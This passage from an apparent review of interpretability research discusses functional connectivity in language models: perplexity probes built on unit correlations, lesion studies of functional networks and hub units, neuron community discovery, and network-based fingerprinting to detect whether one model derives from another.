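In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used functional connectivity to predict how well a model would do on a given text. They measured performance by perplexity, which is low when the model assigns high probability to the tokens that actually come next. For each model, they collected about 10,000 texts of 256 to 1,024 tokens, and for each text they computed the correlations between every pair of units in a layer. They then trained a simple predictor, called a probe, to estimate perplexity from the correlation matrix, and tested it on texts that were not used in training.

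The table shows the share of the variation in perplexity that the better of two kinds of probe predicted from each source.

| Model | From the units' activity | From their correlations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | 91% |
| Pythia-160M | 43% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42% | 91% |

Correlations also predicted perplexity well in models of up to 14 billion parameters. With only the strongest 1% of links, the probe still explained over 60% of the variation in the smaller models.

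This shows that correlations contain a lot of information about performance on a text, but not that they explain it. A correlation matrix depends on the text as well as the model. Repetitive text, for example, is easy to predict and makes units repeat their activity. Length could matter too, because a longer text gives the model more context and reduces chance correlations. Predicting perplexity from length and repetition alone would show how much the correlations add. The matrix also gives the probe far more numbers, since 768 units have 294,528 distinct correlations.

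Zheng and colleagues do not compare the correlations with the weights or divide the units into communities. They say it remains open whether these graphs are modular and whether modularity would affect what the models can do.

### Deleting groups of units

Two of these studies tested whether the model depends on the units that functional connectivity picks out. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used independent component analysis, a method from brain imaging. This method treats the activity of all the units as a mixture of a few signals that are as statistically independent as possible. The units in which a signal is strongest form a "functional network". Unlike communities, these networks can overlap, and many units belong to none.

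One study found ten networks among the 9,216 MLP outputs of GPT-2, then masked those networks to see how well the model could still sort news articles by topic.

| Units masked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.1% |
| 15% of all units, chosen at random | 84.9% |
| Network 10 (72 units) | 84.7% |
| Network 2 (21 units) | 66.4% |
| Network 5 (36 units) | 57.5% |
| All ten networks (under 2% of units) | 55.6% |

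Some networks therefore matter far more than their size suggests, while others hardly matter. In the reverse experiment, Liu, Gao and colleagues kept only the units in a larger set of networks and masked all other MLP outputs. With 1,281 units (14%) kept, accuracy was 86.0%. They do not report a control that kept the same number of random units, and the attention heads were still working normally.

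Random units are an easy baseline to beat, because a few units in a language model can be much more active than the rest. Zheng and colleagues also compared the units with the strongest correlations overall, which they call hubs, with the most active units. In the middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models, they set 1% of the units to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. Zeroing random units lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and zeroing the most active units lowered it by at least 20%. Zeroing hubs lowered it by between 45% in the smallest model and 70% in the largest. Correlations therefore identified important units better than activity alone did.

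However, these lesions may show only that the model cannot run normally without certain units. When Liu, Gao and colleagues masked ten networks in Qwen2.5-3B, its accuracy at judging whether a film review was positive or negative fell from 84% to 0%. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the model must have stopped producing usable answers. They also report that the masked models lost much of their ability to write coherent text. The hubs may not be specific to a task either, since nearly 40 of the top 50 were hubs for every text in the data set. The communities in Lu and Bassett's reservoir, by contrast, changed with the task. Neither study reports a double dissociation between two abilities. Holding the units at their average activity, instead of setting them to zero, would be a less disruptive test.

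*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a method for finding small groups of neurons that support specific behaviours, without anyone choosing the behaviours in advance. It found thousands of these groups in Llama-3.1-8B, including some that support grammatical agreement, copying or arithmetic. On 10.3% of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency within at least one layer. Small groups can therefore account for some of what the model does, but on most prompts no group that small passed both tests.

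The networks that Liu, Gao and colleagues found were also less consistent in larger models. They derived ten template networks from one set of texts and looked for similar networks in individual texts of four kinds. They found 2,716 matches in GPT-2 but only 19 in ChatGLM3-6B, where half the templates had no match. They suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten networks are too few. The method may also be less reliable when a model has more units but the texts are just as short. Liu, Gao and colleagues did not compare the networks with the weights.

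### Do two models share an origin?

Functional networks can be useful even if they do not explain how a model works. In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) used them to test whether one model derives from another, for example because a developer copied its weights and trained it further. They gave both models the same ten texts, extracted 64 networks from each model and averaged the activity of each network's units at every token. They correlated every network in one model with every network in the other and used the highest average correlation as the score. They treat a score above about 0.5 as a sign of common origin.

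The table compares their score with REEF, an existing method that measures the overall similarity of two models' internal activity.

| Pair of models | Relationship | Network score | REEF score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Llemma-7B | same base model, one trained on 700 billion more tokens | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Mistral-7B and Solar-10.7B | second built from the first, with added layers | 0.57 | 0.32 |
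| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | same family, different size | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3-8B | unrelated | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and OpenLLaMA-7B | same architecture, trained separately | 0.21 | 0.42 |

The network score separated related from unrelated models better than REEF did, but related pairs sometimes scored only slightly higher than unrelated ones. The two Qwen2.5 models, for example, scored below 0.5 and not far above an unrelated pair. Models in one family can also share training data without sharing weights, so a moderate score does not prove copying.

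Liu, Ning and colleagues did not lesion the networks or look for matching groups in the weights. They did reorder or rescale the weights in ways that leave the model's output the same, and the score stayed above 0.98. Reordering should make little difference, because it does not change any unit's activity. Rotating the residual stream would be a harder test. Many transformers can produce the same output after such a rotation if the weights are changed to match, but each unit then carries a different mixture of the original activity, so the networks and the score could change.
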